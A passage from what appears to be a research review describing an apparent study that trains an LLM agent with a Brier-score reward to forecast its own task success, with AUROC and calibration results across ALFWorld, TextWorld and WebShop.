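An agent could also warn its user itself, by stating its chance of success at each step. Untrained agents do this poorly, as Barkan and colleagues found on SWE-bench. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to improve these forecasts in Qwen2.5-7B. With every action, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Once the attempt had ended, each forecast received a reward based on the Brier score:

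$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-c^2\right] = 1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when $c$ equals $p$. If the true chance is 30%, forecasting 30% earns 0.79 on average, forecasting 0% earns 0.70 and forecasting 90% earns 0.43. A scoring rule is called proper if an honest forecast earns the highest average score.

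However, the true chance of success depends on what the agent has seen so far. All attempts at a task begin with the same description, so the best initial forecast is close to the agent's usual success rate on that task. The reward therefore encourages the agent to estimate difficulty first, and to separate good attempts from bad ones only when something in the attempt allows it.

In the first experiments, Hathidara trained the agent on recorded attempts at text-based household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventure games in TextWorld, and tasks in WebShop. The table gives AUROCs over all steps. The fourth column is for a baseline that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column is for the trained agent's confidence after removing what those two measures could predict.

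| Environment | Confidence before training | After training | Step number and output length | After training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training improved the forecasts in all three environments, and the most confident tenth of steps belonged to successful attempts more than four times as often as average. But the simple baseline did better in two of the three. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. The adjusted scores were 0.479 to 0.534 before training, so the agent learned something beyond its position in the attempt. Because there was only one recording per game, it could still have learned how difficult each game was.

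Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts, several for each ALFWorld task, using four variants of the reward. Over the first three steps, where the step number does not help predict the outcome, pooled AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A control that learned only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.708. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's task success rate stayed at about 20%.

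Calibration appeared to improve even more, with the Brier score over all steps falling from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Most of this improvement came from the agent lowering its average confidence, from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts were so much longer than successful ones that only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so always forecasting a 5% chance of success would have given a Brier score in the same range.

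Training did not measurably help the agent distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards. On the tasks that had both outcomes before and after training, within-task AUROC fell slightly with every variant, but there were only 7 to 13 such tasks and none of the changes was statistically significant. The agent did learn to recognise difficult tasks sooner: at the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed near chance.

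Live training in TextWorld gave a different result. On tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts. All attempts at a task look the same at the first step, so any real gain there must come from the agent's choice of first action. The trained agent also stated its confidence slightly more often, which could have affected AUROC because a missing forecast counted as 50%. Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.517 for the control that learned only the format and 0.506 for the fully trained agent. Hathidara therefore does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

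Hathidara suggests that learning to tell attempts apart will take training that contrasts successful and failed attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried this on the SWE-agent runs by training an outside predictor directly to rank such attempts. Its within-task AUROC after five turns was 0.547, compared with 0.543 for the ordinary predictor.
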